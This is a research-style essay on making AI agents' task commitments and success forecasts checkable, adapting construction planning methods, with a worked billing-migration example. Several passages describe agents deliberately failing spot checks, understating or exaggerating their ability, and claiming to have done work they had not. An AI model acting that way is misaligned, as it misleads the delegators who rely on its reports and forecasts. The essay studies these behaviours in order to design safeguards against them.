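The simplest safeguard is to reward useful output as well as accuracy, by adding up points for promises instead of calculating the percentage kept. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, with a 75% threshold, a kept promise would earn 1 point, a broken one would lose 3 and declining would score 0. Promising any of the six subtasks with a 60% chance of success would then lose the agent 0.6 points on average, so it should decline them. If the threshold were 20%, a broken promise would lose only 0.25 points, and promising each of the six would earn 0.5 points on average. The agent's best choice would then match the delegator's.

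In the harness search by Chen and colleagues, rewarding only correct stops, with no reward for output, halved the number of new feasible retail tasks that GPT-5.5 completed.

For forecasts, the developer can keep w well below the value of completing the task, but this also makes the penalty for errors small. With w = 0.5, a forecast that is 20 percentage points off lowers the agent's reward by only 0.02 on average, so training may take longer to correct it.

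Neither rule shows whether the agent was right to decline. To check, the delegator can have the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it declined. Suppose an agent declines 60 tasks, giving each a 20% chance of success, and the delegator has it attempt 12. Two or three should succeed if the forecasts are accurate, and about seven if the true chance is 60%. An accurate agent would have seven or more successes in only about one in 250 such samples, so seven successes would be strong evidence that the agent had understated its ability. One or two successes would be consistent with its forecasts.

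If an agent loses points for completing a task it declined, it has a reason to fail the check deliberately. It should instead earn the usual reward for success, and its original forecast should be scored under a safe w. Giving the check to another agent removes this incentive, but that agent's success shows only that the task was feasible, not that the first agent could have done it. Checks of dangerous tasks, such as the payment switch, should run only on a copy of the system.

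The third safeguard is to separate the forecast from the work. One copy of the model can make the forecast and be rewarded for accuracy, while another does the work and is rewarded only for results. This way, the copy that is rewarded for correctly predicting a failure can't cause that failure. Training on recorded runs has a similar effect, because the outcome is already fixed when the model makes its forecast.

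Separation can't be complete, because the delegator uses the forecasts to decide who gets which task. Favouring agents with a high success rate gives them an incentive to forecast low and avoid hard tasks, while favouring agents that complete the most work gives them an incentive to forecast high and get more tasks. Scoring both promised and declined tasks by their value to the delegator reduces both incentives, but only if spot checks are frequent enough to test low forecasts too.

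## What would a commitment procedure for agents look like?

A delegator could get checked commitments from an agent in eight steps. Researchers have tested most of these steps on agents separately, but not as one procedure. A search of preprints and the web found no experiment that applied percent plan complete (PPC) or the Last Planner System's screening for constraints to AI agents, so how the steps fit together is inferred from the construction industry.

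| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define completion | The delegator states what a check must show | Construction, with some evidence from agents |
| 2. Inspect | The agent reads files, tools and settings without changing them | Tested on agents, though the benefit of a separate check is uncertain |
| 3. List blockers | The agent names each blocker and who can remove it | Naming blockers tested on agents; assigning a person comes from construction |
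| 4. Answer | The agent says "will do", "will do if" or "cannot" | Stopping tested on agents; conditional promises come from construction |
| 5. Forecast | The agent gives its chance of success | Tested on agents; usually too high |
| 6. Execute | The agent does the work, or withdraws if a new blocker appears | Tested on agents; they often fail to withdraw |
| 7. Record | The delegator notes the outcome and the reason for any miss | Construction |
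| 8. Correct | The delegator adjusts later forecasts using the record | Tested on agents' past results |

A "will do" becomes a promise only if the agent's estimate of how likely it is to complete the subtask is also above the delegator's threshold for that subtask. The agent should make this estimate assuming that people will remove the blockers it has listed. The delegator can then see what other people must do separately from how likely the agent is to do its part.

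### Deciding what counts as done

An agent can do everything it agreed to do and still fail the task. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents cooperate in the video game Minecraft. In one task, the first agent knew what to make and the second knew which of them was supposed to make it. The agents agreed on who would do what, and the researchers checked separately whether the agents had kept the agreement and whether they had completed the original task.

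In one test, the agents received deliberately wrong information about who should do the crafting. They made 403 commitments in 480 trials and kept all of them, so their PPC would have been 100%, but every trial failed. In another test, models chose the division of work from written descriptions. Of the 2,198 failures after a commitment, 2,181 came from agents keeping a commitment to do the wrong work.

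Tomašev and colleagues recommend delegating a subtask only if the delegator can verify its outcome precisely, and splitting it further if it can't. For example, "Rebuild the monthly reports" could become "produce twelve reports whose totals match the old system to the cent".

A definition can also be too lenient. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes giving each success condition a weight and counting the contract as fulfilled when the combined weight of the conditions met reaches a threshold. With five equally weighted conditions and a threshold of 0.8, a report with the wrong totals would pass if it met the other four conditions. A delegator who uses this rule should make the essential conditions compulsory.

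### Promises the agent has no means to keep

Suppose the billing agent runs only when somebody sends it a message, but it says, "I'll check the backup tonight." *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment. The delegator can detect it immediately by comparing the promise with the agent's tools.

In one test, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters received 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." The models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, and they failed in 45.9% of replies. In most of these failures they promised something they couldn't do, and in the rest they claimed to have done something they hadn't. Human checks showed that the automatic judge was too strict, and the corrected failure rate was at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, though it also judged its own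 replies.

The researchers tried three remedies on the open models. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduling tool | Needless refusals with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent when it runs and what it can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it to use the tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the agent rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

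Checking the replies worked best and caused few needless refusals. The rewriting step made the reply honest but did not set the reminder. In the commitment procedure, this kind of check should happen after the agent answers and before the delegator accepts. If it finds a promise that the agent's tools can't support, the agent can change "will do" to "will do if somebody runs me again tonight".

### A job of twelve subtasks

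Suppose the delegator splits the billing migration into eleven subtasks, and the agent's inspection leads to a twelfth. The delegator requires a 75% chance of success for the payment switch and 50% for each of the other subtasks.

| Subtask | Blocker, and who can remove it | Answer | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export the customer table | None | Will do | 95% | Done |
| Export the refund history | None | Will do | 90% | Done |
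| Create the new tables | None | Will do | 90% | Done |
| Match old fields to new ones | Two "balance" columns (finance manager) | Will do if | 90% | Done |
| Convert the currency amounts | No date for the exchange rates (finance manager) | Will do if | 80% | Missed: rounding errors |
| Copy five years of invoices | First year deleted (nobody) | Cannot | 0% | Not promised |
| Copy the four surviving years (added) | No archive password (IT manager) | Will do if | 90% | Missed: unreadable files |
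| Rebuild the monthly reports | Needs the converted amounts (the agent) | Will do if | 60% | Missed: amounts were wrong |
| Rebuild the tax report | No current tax rates (accountant) | Will do if | 85% | Not promised |
| Write a script to compare row counts | None | Will do | 95% | Done |
| Set up nightly backups | No write permission (IT manager) | Will do if | 80% | Done |
| Point the payment service at the new database | No copy to rehearse on (operations manager) | Will do if | 80% | Not promised |

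The finance and IT managers remove their blockers before the work starts, but the accountant and the operations manager don't. The delegator expects the converted amounts to be ready in time, and so accepts the monthly reports as what Ballard and Tommelein call a reasonable bet. The agent therefore makes nine promises and keeps six. Eight of the nine were on the original list of eleven.

PPC = 6/9 ≈ 67%

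Tasks anticipated = 8/9 ≈ 89%

Tasks made ready = 8/11 ≈ 73%

The squared errors of the nine forecasts add up to 1.885, so

Brier score = 1.885/9 ≈ 0.21

Forecasting 67% for every promised subtask would have scored 0.22, so the agent's forecasts hardly helped distinguish its successes from its failures. They also averaged 86%, 19 points above its actual success rate. But nine results are weak evidence of overconfidence, because even if the forecasts were the true probabilities and the subtasks were independent, the agent would miss three or more about 12% of the time.

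The agent's 60% forecast for the monthly reports assumed that the converted amounts would be right, so it is unclear whether that forecast should count. Without it, the agent's Brier score is 0.19, the same as a constant forecast would get on the remaining eight tasks. The delegator should decide how to treat such cases before the work starts, so that nobody can use them afterwards to excuse a bad forecast.

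At this stage, the reasons for the three misses are more useful than the score. The rounding errors suggest testing the agent's conversions on a few amounts first. The unreadable files show that the inspection should include opening a sample of files instead of only listing them. The reports failed because of the rounding errors, so the delegator should have waited for the amounts to pass their check before accepting the promise about the reports.

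Prakash (2026) proposes in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* that failures be recorded in fixed categories, each with its own response. For example, the delegator would retry or switch to another agent after a runtime error, but would always choose a different agent after a capability failure. Prakash doesn't test whether these categories lead to better decisions. The recorded outcome should come from checking the result, as when the harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* reads a saved file back from disk instead of relying on what the screen shows.

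The agent should have withdrawn its promise about the invoices when it found the unreadable files. The delegator could then have released it and accepted the readable invoices. In a group conversation, it may be unclear who is entitled to release the agent. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that this should depend on a person's standing in relation to the promise, not on rank. Under that rule, a senior manager with no part in the migration could not release the agent on the delegator's behalf.

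### Subtasks that depend on one another

The monthly reports were one step in a short sequence. If a sequence has ten subtasks, each with an independent 90% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time, as calculated at the beginning. Suppose that each 90% combines a 95% chance that nothing blocks the subtask with a 95% chance that the agent then does it correctly. Removing every blocker beforehand raises the chance of finishing the whole sequence to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the delegator instead leaves the blockers but detects each failure and has the agent retry once, with an independent 90% chance of success, each subtask succeeds 99% of the time and the whole sequence about 90%. Retries help less in practice because a blocker such as a missing password will stop the second attempt too.

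The timing of the promises also matters. If the agent promises all ten subtasks at the start and the work stops at the first failure, it completes 5.9 of them on average, for a PPC of 59%. If it promises each subtask only after the previous one has passed its check, it keeps 90% of its promises. Promising one subtask at a time doesn't change the 35% chance of finishing all ten, but it keeps people who rely on the later subtasks from planning around promises that are likely to fail.

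When tasks depend on one another, a delegator therefore needs to track completed sequences as well as PPC. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) comes close to this. It measures plan adherence as the share of still-needed steps that an agent completes within its budget, and separately reports how often the agent completes all of them. Unlike PPC, plan adherence leaves out steps that turn out to be unnecessary. That is fairer to an agent that finds a shortcut, but someone has to judge which steps were needed.

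Some evidence also favours longer commitments. Zhu and colleagues trained one set of Minecraft agents to commit to several steps at once and another to decide again after each stage. On new kinds of task, the agents that committed to several steps succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the others, even though they had less training data. But the game world didn't change unexpectedly, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to revise a long commitment when something goes wrong. A reasonable compromise is to plan the whole sequence but promise only the part whose inputs have passed their checks.

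### A model can change before its record is useful

A delegator may have only months to learn how reliable a model is before its developer replaces it, whereas a foreman may know a crew for years. The billing job produced nine results, so collecting 50 would take six such jobs, and even 50 would leave a wide margin of error. By then the delegator may be using a different model. Prakash notes that even quality scores verified by an outside party can become outdated when a developer updates or retrains a model.

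The delegator should therefore record the model and harness with each forecast, and keep facts about the work separately. Old forecasts may be of little use for a new model, but the archive will still contain unreadable files and the finance manager will still be the person who knows the exchange rates.

Agents also have an advantage over crews here, because a delegator can test a new model on old work, while a contractor can't ask a new crew to rebuild last year's walls. The delegator can keep 50 finished subtasks with their original inputs, then have the new model forecast and attempt all of them on copies in a short time. If the old subtasks resemble the new ones, this would give the delegator a first correction to the model's forecasts before it does any live work.

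### Copies fail together

Two copies of one model are likely to misread an instruction in the same way, whereas two crews may make different mistakes. Suppose ten companies each let a copy of the same model switch their payment service, and each switch has a 90% chance of success. If all the failures come from a shared mistake, all ten switches fail together one time in ten, which would almost never happen if the failures were independent.

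A second opinion from a copy should therefore count for less than one from a different model or a person. Using different models helps only partly, since the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested often agreed and were usually wrong when they did. Tomašev and colleagues warn that using too few kinds of agent makes failures more correlated and can cause disruption to spread.

The fallback for an important promise should use a different model or a person. When one copy of a model misses a promise, the delegator should recheck other copies' outstanding promises on similar work, because the miss is evidence that they may miss theirs too.

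### Agents don't bargain like foremen

A foreman who accepts an impossible plan has to answer to the crew and the next trade, and may lose future work. These pressures encourage the foreman to ask for missing materials or a later date. An agent doesn't face similar pressures unless its developer or delegator creates them, and its training may favour agreeing to requests.

The procedure can't rely on the agent to start a negotiation. The delegator should require an answer about blockers for each subtask, avoid leading questions, and act on every conditional commitment ("will do if").

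A record of kept promises can partly replace a foreman's reputation. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could improve its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, so the record should include commitment level as well as PPC.

Agents' descriptions of their own quality are a poor substitute for such a record. In a simulation by Prakash, three of ten agents exaggerated their quality enough to appear better than all the others. Always choosing the agent with the highest claimed quality gave results averaging 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality.

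The size of this effect depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Believing the claims was worse than choosing at random in 10 of the 36 versions of the simulation that varied these assumptions. A test with real Claude models found a difference in the same direction, with average scores of 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10, but it had only ten tasks.

### When trying beats asking

A failed attempt by an agent may cost a few cents, whereas a crew that can't work may cost a day's wages. Asking first is worthwhile only if it prevents enough damage. Let p be the chance of success, b the gain from success and c the loss from failure. If asking catches a share s of the failures, wrongly stops a share f of the successes and costs k, its average value is

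s(1 − p)c − fpb − k

The table uses the stakes from the billing example. It assumes an 80% chance of success, and that asking catches 75% of failures but wrongly stops 5% of attempts that would have succeeded.

| | Comparing row counts | Switching the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from success, loss from failure | $100, $25 | $500, $1,500 |
| Average loss prevented by asking | $3.75 | $225 |
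| Average gain lost to needless stops | $4.00 | $20 |
| Value of asking, before its cost | −$0.25 | $205 |

Asking is worth up to $205 for the payment switch, but it would do slight harm for the row counts even if it were free. The assumption that asking catches 75% of the failures is optimistic for many kinds of blocker, but if it caught only 25%, it would still be worth $55 for the payment switch.

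Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend that the delegator skip the delegation procedure and go straight to the work when a task falls below what they call a complexity floor, meaning it is short, fairly certain to succeed and not critical. For some older models, forecasting the cost of a software task used more tokens than doing the task.

Trying first makes sense only if the delegator can see that an attempt failed and can undo its effects. Comparing row counts usually meets both conditions, but sending invoices to customers doesn't, because nobody can unsend them. When an attempt fails, the agent should check whether something is blocking it before trying again. The harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* partly enforces this by warning the agent when an action keeps failing in the same way and then refusing to run that action.

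### Protocols for delegation between agents

Several parts of the procedure appear in the contract net protocol, which Smith (1980) demonstrated in *The Contract Net Protocol* on a simulated network of computers and sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. The computer that announces a task states which computers are eligible to bid, and later awards the contract. Bids are binding. Only idle computers may bid, which resembles the rule that a foreman should promise only what the crew has capacity to do.

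A bid can also be conditional. A computer that lacks a signal-processing procedure can bid and state that it needs the procedure, which then arrives with the award. This works like "will do if", but the condition can only be something that one computer can send to another. A computer that receives a task directly, without bidding, can refuse and give a reason.

The protocol also helps the announcing computer find out why nobody bids. It can ask the others to reply at once if they are busy or ineligible, or if they ranked the task too low. If they are all busy, it can wait and announce the task again. If none is eligible, waiting won't help, but the announcing computer may be able to relax the requirements.

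Smith's bidders could reliably list their sensors and didn't have to predict their success. A language model can't reliably predict which subtasks it will get right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the protocol to language models by adding confidence, time and resource needs to each bid. In its sample code, agents have ten seconds to bid after a task is announced, which would leave them little time to inspect a database first.

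Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, tested an auction in which each model states its confidence for a subtask. The system adjusts that number using a correction based on public test questions, then subtracts a penalty for cost. It can also update the correction as new results arrive. This is the closest test of the forecast and correction steps working together, though the subtasks were parts of exam and research questions.

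The gains were uneven. On 2,000 exam questions, the system answered 71.9% correctly and the stronger of its two models alone answered 68.1%, but the system also split the questions into steps, which may have helped. On scientific programming problems that already came in parts, so that no separate planner was used, the system scored 44.4% and the stronger model 44.2%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small gain to a correction based on programming contests instead of scientific code. On questions about scientific papers, also without a separate planner, the average score rose from 60.5 to 65.0. Choosing between the models was more useful here because one was better at finding information and the other at strict reasoning.

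Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, can already transmit parts of such an exchange. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* for the protocol lists a state for tasks that need more input and another for tasks that an agent has rejected because it can't or won't proceed. The Agentic AI Foundation also lists a state for missing authorization. These states roughly correspond to "will do if" and "cannot". But the "submitted" state means only that the agent has acknowledged the task, so a delegator who wants a promise has to ask for it in a message.

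The protocol also assumes that the delegator can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Tang and colleagues checked agents' promises against their tools. A delegator using this protocol can't do that, so it depends more on a record of the agent's results.

### AI tools that look for construction constraints

Researchers have also used language models to help construction planners with the screening itself. *An AI Copilot for Make-Ready Planning in the Last Planner System* (Lagos, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds the earlier tasks whose descriptions are most similar to a new task's. It then looks up the constraints and reasons for failure that planners recorded for those tasks and makes three suggestions.

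All three suggestions were sound for 69% of tasks, a 60% relative improvement over a system based on frequent patterns in the records. The same approach could help with the third step of the agent procedure. If earlier attempts to copy invoices failed because of unreadable files, the system could suggest checking for unreadable files before the agent promises another copy. These blockers would come from the record of past work, so they would still be useful after the model changes.

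Qi, Xu and Zheng (2026), in *A multi-agent data-to-model workflow for make-ready assessment*, used several AI agents to judge task readiness from an ordinary progress schedule. The agents standardize the task descriptions, work out which tasks depend on others, reconstruct how far the work has got and help score each task's readiness. The researchers demonstrated the method on one high-rise project. A schedule can show that earlier work is unfinished, but it may not show that a drawing contains an error or that a delivery is late, so a planner would still need to check such constraints elsewhere.
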